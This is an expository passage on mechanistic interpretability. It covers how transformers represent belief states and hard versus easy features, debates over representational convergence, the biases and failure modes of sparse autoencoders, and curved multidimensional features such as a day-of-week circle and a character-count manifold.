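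Shai and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers trained on next-token prediction reproduce this pattern in their activations. Researchers usually test for it with a regression. They run the network on many sequences, record the residual stream h for each one, and calculate the exact belief η with Bayes' rule. They then use least squares to find the matrix M and vector v that bring Mh + v closest to η. If the fit also holds for new sequences, the residual stream contains the belief in linear form. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a transformer that had learned to predict two interacting agents, each with its own hidden state. The regression explained at least 99.2% of the variance in the beliefs about each agent.

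A good fit doesn't prove that the network uses the belief, so Ehrlich and colleagues also intervened. They took the part of the stream that encodes the belief about one agent and replaced it with the belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and the predictions that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. The method didn't work for every process they tried.

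The transformers also kept the beliefs about the two agents in separate parts of the stream. If one agent requires three states and the other six, a joint belief about every combination takes 3 × 6 − 1 = 17 dimensions, while two separate beliefs take 2 + 5 = 7. So these networks factored their variables, as in the colour and shape example. However, coarse-graining the sequences disrupted the separation.

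The architecture shapes the variables too. Bayes' rule computes each new belief from the one before. A single attention layer can't do this because it handles all positions in parallel and can only add up vectors from earlier tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues show that the layer approximates the belief by starting from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and adding a separate correction for each token. In this version of Mess3, a token's correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each position further back.

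| Tokens seen | Belief from Bayes' rule | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |
| A, A | (0.73, 0.13, 0.13) | (0.75, 0.13, 0.13) |
| A, B | (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) | (0.35, 0.53, 0.13) |
| A, A, A | (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) | (0.83, 0.09, 0.09) |

After a long run of A's, the probability of the first state levels off at 0.82 under Bayes' rule, while the sum reaches 0.93. The activations after the attention layer form a fractal that matches these sums. The MLP then transforms the activations into a pattern that closely matches the exact beliefs. The training objective explains this final pattern, but explaining the intermediate sums requires knowing how attention works.

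Experiments on Mess3 can't show whether a network represents more about the future than its next prediction requires, because in that process the belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other. The same regression also can't be run on a large language model, because nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, if there is one. The nearest equivalents are networks trained on games, such as the Othello models whose activations encode the board.

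### Features learned equally well but represented unequally

In modular addition and Mess3, the variables that matter for the loss are also easy to see in the activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested whether this is true in general in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained a four-layer MLP on lists of 32 ones and zeros to answer two questions. The easy question is whether one particular input is 1, and the hard question is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The remaining 27 inputs are noise.

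The two features are statistically independent, and each has its own output. After training, the network answers both questions correctly on every held-out test example. Losing either feature would reduce accuracy on its output to chance and raise the loss on that output from nearly zero to ln 2, or about 0.69. The two features are therefore equally important to the loss.

To measure how strongly the network represents a feature, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, fitted a regression that predicts the last hidden layer's activations from the feature's value, then calculated the share of the variance it explains. The easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Variance is proportional to the square of distance, so the easy feature moves the activations roughly three times as far. The output layer can compensate with a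 larger weight on the hard feature, so the network's answers don't get worse. Over 40% of the variance may be explained by neither feature. Since the network has only two outputs, at most two directions in this layer can affect its behaviour.

The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap shrank, but the easy feature still dominated. The gap also arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps. For example, it could compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These steps take up variance that the regression doesn't credit to the feature itself. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also credited it with the variance from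 every pattern of its four inputs.

Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

Networks don't always represent simple features more strongly than hard ones. When fully trained with the popular optimiser Adam and a moderate amount of dropout (switching off random neurons during training), MLPs represented the hard feature slightly more strongly. ResNets, which are image models with skip connections, represented the shape of a single object more strongly than its colour, even though colour was easier to learn. In these cases, too, a feature's share of the variance depended on things other than how necessary it was to the network.

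The network uses the hard feature substantially, despite that feature's small share of the variance. By pushing the activations along each feature's direction, Lampinen and colleagues could flip the answer to either question without affecting the other, and flipping the hard answer took a smaller push. But when they kept only the two principal components with the most variance, the network still answered the easy question perfectly and did no better than chance on the hard one. They had to keep at least four components before the hard answers improved.

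They point out that SAEs may have a similar bias, because squared reconstruction error also favours features with high variance. In the MLP, leaving out the hard feature would raise the reconstruction error by about 5% of the variance, but the network would lose one of its two answers.

### Do different objectives lead to the same representation?

Other researchers think that the objective matters less than these examples suggest. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if their architectures, objectives and types of data differ. The best-known evidence comes from giving captions to a language model and the matching photographs to an image model, then checking whether both networks represent the same pairs of items as similar. Better language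 models seemed to match image models more closely, even though the language models had learned to predict text and the image models had learned tasks such as classifying photographs or filling in missing parts.

If this is right, features mostly reflect structure in the data, so a dictionary that finds this structure would often find the network's variables as well.

The strength of the evidence depends on how one measures similarity. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities between items in one network with that in another, and usually gives a score between 0 and 1. Mutual nearest neighbours, a more local measure, finds the ten items most similar to each item in each network and counts how many are on both lists.

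*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that CKA inflates the scores of larger networks. With a limited number of items, even unrelated activations get a positive score, and the score rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score well by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, recorded how high the scores went, and rescaled the real scores to correct for this.

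Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 photographs with captions. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks' representations became more alike in which items were close to each other, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker kind of convergence the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

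*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) analyses an idealised model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. In this model, two learners with different contrastive objectives, given enough data, agree on which items are closer together, because the data determine that. Their geometries still differ, because how far apart the items are depends on the objective.

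The objective also affects what real image models represent. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 of them on 23 sets of images. The models grouped more clearly by training objective than by architecture or size, and those trained on images with captions had the most similar representations. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, many pairs of models both performed well despite having quite different representations. However, only the models trained with captions had used the very largest datasets, so the study can't completely separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data.

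Some of the similarity between language models' representations does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between transformers with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made the networks less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared statistics in the text. These numbers are hard to take at face value given what Gröger and colleagues found about CKA, but they do show that a high score doesn't prove that networks share a model of the world.

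*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing four models. The three that predict text from left to right had representations more similar to each other, as measured by CKA, than to those of the fourth, which reads in both directions. Most of the models grouped words that appear in similar contexts more reliably than synonyms, as expected if the grouping came from which words occur together.

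Some researchers remain much more confident that networks converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence already overwhelming, though it adds that there is no consensus about what the networks are converging on.

### What the measures can and cannot show

Similarity scores such as CKA have the same weakness as other measures based on variance. Suppose two networks have each learned two independent features. They share one easy feature, and their other features are unrelated. If the easy feature has ten times the variance of the other one, similar to the ratio Lampinen and colleagues found, the networks' CKA score is 100/101, or 0.99. If all the features had equal variance, the score would be 0.5. Two networks can therefore get a nearly perfect score even when half of what each has learned is different.

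In the MLP experiments, a network that had learned both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that large models might converge partly because they all learn the easiest features, which any objective would teach. They also take seriously the more optimistic possibility that there are only a few efficient ways to represent the world.

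In the experiments on small networks, researchers designed the tasks so that one known variable would be useful, then looked for that variable. This can show that an objective can create a feature, but not how many of a language model's features arose this way. The inputs in modular addition had no structure of their own to compete with the circle the network learned, whereas ordinary text has plenty.

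The data and the objective are also hard to separate in language models. The correct next token is part of the text, so changing the text changes the targets. The MLP experiments were a cleaner test because they kept the inputs the same and changed the targets. The representations changed a great deal. Fine-tuning makes a similar change to a language model that has already learned from ordinary text.

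The two networks in the colour and shape example would get a perfect score on any of these measures, although they have different features. Convergence may be a good reason to expect networks trained on the same world to contain much of the same information, but we can't infer from it how their later layers divide that information into features.

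## What a sparse dictionary selects

The second premise is that researchers fit dictionaries by criteria other than the network's training objective. The SAE formulas show that the criteria differ, but not how much the difference matters. For a single direction, we can work out exactly what the dictionary objective keeps and drops.

### The rule for a single direction

Suppose a feature points along a direction of length 1, at right angles to everything else in the dictionary, and has amplitude a on some input. A latent with the same direction takes the value z. With an L1 penalty, this latent's share of the loss is

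(a − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0

The slope with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when z = a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2, that value would be negative, and the best allowed choice is zero. So the rule is

z = max(0, a − λ/2)

With λ = 0.4, the cut-off is 0.2. A feature of amplitude 1.0 gets a latent value of 0.8 and a loss of 0.36, compared with 1.0 if the dictionary leaves it out. For a feature of amplitude 0.15, the loss is 0.0225 if the dictionary leaves it out and 0.06 if the latent reproduces it in full, so the dictionary drops it.

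Suppose that no later layer uses the first feature, while a later layer multiplies the second by 20 and adds the result to one token's score. That adds 3 to the score and makes the token's odds about 20 times higher, which can easily decide the next token. The dictionary still keeps the first feature and drops the second, because the formula doesn't include a feature's effect on the output.

The other variants have different cut-offs. A JumpReLU penalty on the number of active latents favours keeping a feature when a² is greater than λ, so with λ = 0.4 the cut-off is 0.63. Features above the cut-off keep their full size. TopK has no fixed cut-off. It keeps the K largest features on each input, so whether it keeps a given feature depends on what else is active.

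How often a feature occurs also affects whether the dictionary includes it. Under the L1 rule, encoding a feature lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)² each time it is on, so a feature that is on for a fraction p of inputs lowers the average loss by p(a − λ/2)². With λ = 0.4, a feature of amplitude 1 that appears once in 100 inputs lowers the average loss by 0.0064. A feature twice as large that appears once in 10,000 inputs lowers it by about 0.0003, roughly a twentieth as much. When latents are scarce, the dictionary will tend to leave out the rare feature.

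Favoring variables with large amplitudes would be harmless if a network's important variables always had them. Interference somewhat favors large amplitudes, since a larger variable is easier to read among overlapping ones. But later weights can compensate for a small amplitude. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a feature with about 5% of the variance determined one of the network's two answers.

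### Why latents avoid nesting

In a full dictionary, several latents are usually active at once, and whether a feature gets its own latent depends on what the other latents reconstruct. Suppose a model has a feature for dogs, with direction p, and a feature for labradors, with direction c at right angles to p. Both have amplitude 1, so a poodle gives p and a labrador gives p + c. If the dictionary has one latent for each feature, both fire on labradors, and their activations add up to 2 (ignoring the small reduction from the L1 penalty).

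If the labrador latent's direction tilts slightly towards "dog", to c + 0.1p, and the dog latent's value on labradors drops to 0.9, the total is still p + c, so the reconstruction is as good as before. The length of c + 0.1p is 1.005, which becomes the labrador latent's value. The two values then add up to 1.905, down from 2, so the penalty falls. Tilting further lowers it more, until the labrador latent points along p + c with a value of 1.41 and the dog latent is off on labradors. The dictionary then has one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs.

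The tilt adds no reconstruction error because every labrador is a dog. If the labrador feature sometimes occurred without the dog feature, the tilted latent would add some unwanted "dog" on those inputs. The dog latent couldn't cancel it, because its value can't go below zero. With enough inputs like that, anything more than a slight tilt would increase the overall loss.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version of this. In an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no latent fires only when another one does, unless the two have the same direction. The proof uses a condition on the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For a dictionary of two latents that are each sometimes off, take one latent's values z on the inputs where the other is off, and let m be its average over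 all inputs. Then minus the cosine must lie between the smallest and largest values of

(z − m)/m

Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too. On those inputs, z is always 0 and the expression is always −1, so the cosine would have to be 1. The expression has a much wider range for two independent sparse features. If a latent has value 1 on 5% of inputs, for example, the expression runs from −1 to 19, and any angle satisfies the condition. Mutually exclusive categories also satisfy it at any angle, as long as each is off at least half the time.

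This accounts for two patterns that had puzzled researchers, feature splitting and feature absorption. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate latents for base64 digits, base64 letters and so on. In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, the broad latent remains but doesn't fire on some of the inputs it should cover. For instance, a latent for words that start with S may not fire on "short", because a narrower latent for that word already includes the "starts with S" direction. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "everything else".

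If the network's later layers read a single "starts with S" variable, absorption splits it across the broad latent and many latents for individual words. A researcher who switched off the broad latent to test the variable would leave it intact for "short", because that word's own latent carries it. The proof covers only the L1 penalty, but absorption also reduces the number of active latents on each labrador example from two to one, so penalties that count active latents favour it too.

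Dorrell checked an SAE trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 latents, no pair violated the condition on web text like the SAE's training data, but there were violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, a latent for French loan words fires so widely that it is on whenever a latent for a grammatical word is on. The SAE's latents are not nested on the kind of data that shaped them, so their lack of nesting is not evidence that the network itself lacks nested variables.

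Similarly, a dictionary can stably leave a feature in the reconstruction error if the feature varies enough while each latent is off. A feature that occurs only alongside some latent fails this condition, and leaving it out distorts that latent's direction. For example, if there is a dog latent but no labrador latent, the dog latent's direction has to tilt towards labradors, even if the dog and labrador directions are at right angles in the network. The tilted direction is then slightly wrong for all other dogs.

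A dictionary can also split one variable into two latents. Because latents can't be negative, a variable that goes both above and below its usual value requires a pair of latents with opposite directions. Sun and colleagues found such pairs in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, among latents that fire on 10% to 50% of inputs. Dorrell showed that for a single variable and a small penalty, the best dictionary uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite ones otherwise.

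A larger dictionary would help with rare features by providing more latents, but it would also encourage splitting. Dorrell shows that, in the notation used here, extra latents stop lowering the loss once no input has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2. In an unlimited dictionary, the feature of amplitude 0.15 wouldn't disappear when it occurred with a larger feature, since every combination could have its own latent. But no latent would represent the small feature alone, so it would be fragmented across those latents instead of omitted.

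### The shape that each encoder assumes

So far, we have assumed that z takes its best value for every input. A real SAE has to compute z in one step with its encoder, which limits z further. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit geometrically. The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix to get a list of pre-activations, then projects that list onto a set of allowed lists, which means replacing it with the closest allowed list.

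In the three-latent example from the first section, the pre-activations were (2.0, 0.1, −1.28). ReLU projects them onto the closest list without negative numbers, which is (2.0, 0.1, 0). TopK also limits how many numbers can be above zero, so with K = 1 the closest allowed list is (2.0, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines two projections. The first subtracts the threshold and applies ReLU. The second projects onto lists of zeros and ones, which determine where to add the threshold back. With a threshold of 0.5, the first step gives (1.5, 0, 0) and the second adds 0.5 to the first entry, giving (2.0, 0, 0).

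The allowed set determines the region of activation space in which a latent can fire. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can fire on one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. For TopK, the region is made of wedges that spread out from a point, so concepts have to differ in direction for a latent to separate them. TopK also uses a fixed number of latents for every input, so it suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

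A flat boundary cannot isolate the middle one of three concepts that lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. A latent that fires above 1.5 catches the second concept but also the third. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions, where a straight line could separate the clusters farthest out but not those closer in. They scored latents by F1, which is high only if a latent fires on nearly all of a concept and on little else. A latent that fires on its own concept and on two other equally common ones would score 0.5. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect 1 on the separable concept and never exceeded 0.5 on the other. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both.

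In another experiment, they placed five clusters in a space of 128 dimensions. The clusters had similar total variance but spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for every cluster, and its error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension. So any fixed K was too small for some clusters or larger than others needed. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and kept the error below 20% for nearly all of them.

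Hindupur and colleagues then built SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to the distance between an activation and a set of stored points. It reached an F1 of 1 on both concepts in the first experiment, and its best latents matched parts of speech perfectly in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. But SpaDE makes its own assumption, that concepts lie at different places in activation space. Its latents can also become too specialised if the sparsity setting is too strong.

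In all of these tests, each input belongs to exactly one concept. SAEs were designed for inputs on which several features add up, so a defender of SAEs could argue that the clusters were never features in the intended sense. Researchers also chose the part-of-speech categories themselves, and no one had traced them as variables into later layers. Still, the experiments show that two SAEs with similar reconstruction and sparsity can return different concepts from the same activations solely because their encoders differ.

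### When L0 is wrong

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, where fewer active latents make the description simpler but the reconstruction worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that a wrong L0 also makes the latents' directions wrong.

Suppose two perpendicular features of amplitude 1 often occur together, but the SAE can activate only one latent at a time. A latent that points exactly along the first feature has a squared error of 0 when that feature is alone and 1 when both are on. If its direction tilts to (1, 0.3), rescaled to length 1, the errors are 0.08 and 0.45. The tilted latent mixes the two features, but its average error is lower than the correct latent's if the second feature is present in more than about 13% of the cases where the first one is.

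Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing in trained SAEs. They made artificial activations from five perpendicular features, each on 40% of the time, so an average input had two on. The first feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. They then started an SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, that component was negative.

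A latent for French poetry could therefore contain a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature because the two rarely appear together. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on an average input, an L0 of 5 damaged every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents but left many correct ones. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an average squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by reconstruction at equal sparsity, which here would favor the trained SAE over the one with the true features.

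The true L0 of a real model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly latents that should be off line up with the activations, because a latent that mixes many features lines up with almost anything. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this measure rises sharply when L0 falls below about 200. Single latents and small groups of latents also predict labelled properties best at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

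If that is right, current dictionaries miss some features because their L0 is poorly set, and retraining could recover them. JumpReLU SAEs may make it easier to set L0 well, because on the artificial data their L0 stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalties. But one L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed.

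### Recovering planted features

Those experiments achieved perfect recovery on easy data, which had fewer features than dimensions and no overlap between features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder test. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation vector by adding up about 20 of them, chosen at random. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can differ between inputs. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once.

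In the simpler version, where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent's direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

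In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to be true of real text. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. The features they recovered were almost all the most common ones, as we would expect from the average saving p(a − λ/2)².

The test gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right L0, and recovery could be even harder in real activations because they contain correlated features. But the artificial data were also unusually crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. That is about three times as many per dimension as in a typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B, which has an L0 of 160 in 2,304 dimensions. We therefore can't use the results to estimate what share of a language model's features an SAE would recover. They do show that an SAE can explain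 71% of the variance while missing more than 90% of the features.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason for this. It assumes that activations are sums of features so sparse that usually no more than one is on. A dictionary can then reach near-zero error by combining several latents to reproduce each feature's vector, even if none of those latents points in the feature's direction. When there are more latents than features, many such solutions exist, and some contain none of the true directions. Peng and colleagues could prove that only one dictionary fits because they assumed much more about which combinations of features occur.

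Gradient descent can also get stuck at a bad solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent fires on both features and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while the other never fires. The error is large, but the gradient is zero, so training stops there. Their remedy requires knowing some feature directions in advance. Fixing some of the latents to those directions improved recovery of the remaining features on artificial data and real activations.

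### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers can't count recovered features in a real language model, so they rely on indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether these measures can tell a trained SAE from one that is partly random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the middle of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, each latent's direction is random and never changes, so training can adjust only when the latent fires and how strongly.
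- In the frozen-encoder version, the pattern of inputs that activates each latent is random, and training adjusts the threshold and the direction.
- In the soft-frozen version, training can change everything, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table shows the share of variance explained, how accurately the single best latent predicts a labelled property, and a score for causal editing. To test editing, the researchers copied latent values from one word to another. For example, copying from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but should not change its answer about which language Parisians speak.

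| BatchTopK SAE, L0 of 160 | Variance explained | Single-latent accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Another test measured how interpretable the latents were. One language model described each latent based on the examples that activated it most strongly, and another used that description to guess which of 100 new passages would activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

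Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped SAEs match the trained ones, but that conclusion depends mostly on the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions usually have a cosine of about 0.02. So training could turn every soft-frozen latent a long way towards a real feature. The researchers calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, but this rules out only close alignment, not partial alignment.

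The versions with fully random parts did worse. Only about 30% of frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons of single-latent accuracy and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. Each comparison used just three training runs per version, so the comparisons without a significant difference could easily have missed a real one.

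Still, the random controls scored close to trained SAEs on measures that researchers have used as evidence of success. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a labelled property by chance, and a trained encoder can make random directions useful. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. If a half-random dictionary nearly passes a test, passing it is weak evidence for a trained dictionary, but that doesn't show the trained dictionary is wrong.

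Another problem is that interpretability scores usually give each latent equal weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest share of the total activation were harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. Sparser SAEs concentrated more of the activation in a few latents, so a lower L0 may partly hide mixed features in the most active latents instead of separating them.

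### Random networks and random seeds

Another control randomises the network instead of the dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores do not distinguish such a network from a trained one.

One likely reason is that a random network still gives different tokens different activations. A latent that fires only on the word "because" is easy to describe and predict, even if nothing in the network uses it. Latents that fire consistently score well on the description test, and that consistency can come from the text alone.

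A third control keeps the network and data fixed and varies only the SAE's random initialization. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. If so, either the activations don't determine a single best dictionary or training doesn't reliably find it. At most one of the learned dictionaries can fully match the network's own features, although two runs could each contain many correct latents or split the same broad features in different ways.

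The number of shared latents also depends on how closely two latents must match to count as shared. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 10% of training, when a JumpReLU SAE had already reached most of its final explained variance, many directions still had a cosine of about 0.8 with their random starting points. If two latents from different runs track the same feature, and each direction is 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts feature, their cosine is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which would be a mismatch under a strict threshold. Disagreement between runs could therefore mean that they found different features or the same ones imprecisely. In either case, a single latent's direction is not a reliable guide to the direction the network uses.

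### Dictionaries built from known variables

The most direct defence of SAEs compares them with a dictionary of variables that a network is known to use. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) makes this comparison for indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that solve the task. Roughly, some heads detect which name occurs twice and where, and later heads use this information to copy the other name.

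Based on that work, Makelov and colleagues used three variables: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first. They built a supervised dictionary with a vector for each value of each variable. For example, the vector for "the name that occurs once is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. They reconstructed an activation vector by adding its three dictionary vectors to the overall average. They could change the network's record of this name from Mary to Mike by subtracting the Mary vector and adding the Mike vector.

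They then ran the same tests on both kinds of dictionary. They replaced activations with their reconstructions to see whether the network could still do the task, then removed the reconstructed part to see whether the network could do the task with only the error term. They also edited one variable at a time and checked whether the latents' descriptions matched their effects. An SAE didn't need to contain the same vectors as the supervised dictionary, as long as it gave similar control over the network.

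SAEs trained on sentences from the task and SAEs trained on general web text both had interpretable latents for the task. Some of the SAEs trained on task sentences could be used to edit the variables about as well as the supervised dictionary, and two recent variants, TopK and Gated SAEs, did best. This is better evidence for SAEs than a high interpretability score, because the variables came from a study of what later parts of the network use.

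Makelov and colleagues also saw the biases that the selection rule and the optimality conditions predict. The SAEs tended to learn features of larger magnitude, and they often split what looked like one concept into many latents. The team reproduced both effects in toy models. The sentences in this task follow a template, so much of what varies between them is the names and their order, which are the variables the network needs. In ordinary text, those variables compete for latents with everything else that varies.

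## Features that are curves, regions or change with context

The variables in the indirect object task have discrete values, such as a particular name, so a dictionary can give each value its own direction. Many other things a network might track, such as temperature, date or position in a line of text, vary continuously or in a cycle. If a network stores one of these as a curve or a region in activation space, no single latent can represent all of it.

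### Days of the week on a circle

In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the days are evenly spaced, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Over a whole week the two coordinates are uncorrelated, but they aren't independent. If the first is 1, the second has to be 0, and if the first is 0.62, the second has to be 0.78 or −0.78. Choosing different axes doesn't remove this dependence. Both coordinates are also nonzero for most days.

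A multi-dimensional feature is one that takes two or more numbers to specify and can't be split into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the activation vector as

x = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + …

Here fᵢ is a list of dᵢ numbers, all zero on most inputs, and the columns of the matrix Sᵢ are the directions the feature occupies. If every dᵢ is 1, this is the usual sum of single directions.

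A circle is useful for the same reason as in modular addition. Moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, and the same matrix can perform it from any starting day.

Engels and colleagues also edited the circle while models solved problems such as naming the day two days after Monday, and the answers changed to match. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) averaged the activations for each day over 420 prompts, moved the activations in small steps from one day's average to the next, and asked the model what day it was. The model's probabilities shifted smoothly from, say, Wednesday to Thursday.

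This smooth shift shows that the activations in this region affect the answer. It's weaker evidence that the model treats the week as one variable, because two unrelated directions for Wednesday and Thursday would probably give a similar result. Stronger evidence would be a later layer that performs the same operation on every point of a curve.

### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found such an operation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The team studied how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Neither the line width nor the number of characters in each token is given, so the model has to infer both. The team rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

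In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word with its space and full stop takes ten. The model therefore has to count the characters so far, infer the limit from earlier lines, estimate the space left and compare it with the length of the next word.

To see how the model represents the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. When they replaced the part of the stream in these six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model's prediction of whether to break the line changed. Deleting this part raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break.

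A single direction would represent the count poorly, even though a linear regression on the stream predicts it with an R² of 0.985. To keep neighbouring counts distinguishable despite noise, the model would have to space 150 values widely along a straight line, and the largest would be far larger than the smallest. Transformers also rescale their activations between layers, which removes most differences in length.

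Representing the count and the line width along a straight line also makes them difficult to compare. An attention head scores two positions by taking a dot product. If the count and the width are single numbers, this score is their product, which keeps growing as the line of text fills up rather than peaking when the line is nearly full.

On a circle, the comparison is easy. In a simplified version, a count of i is at an angle of 2i degrees, and a width of k is at 2k degrees. If the head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees, the dot product is

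cos(2(k − i − 5)°)

This score is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width, but the peak is broad. With 15 characters remaining, the score is still 0.94. Adding a second circle with 20 degrees per character sharpens the peak, giving a total of 2 with five characters remaining and 0 with 15, but the total rises again to 1.81 when 23 remain.

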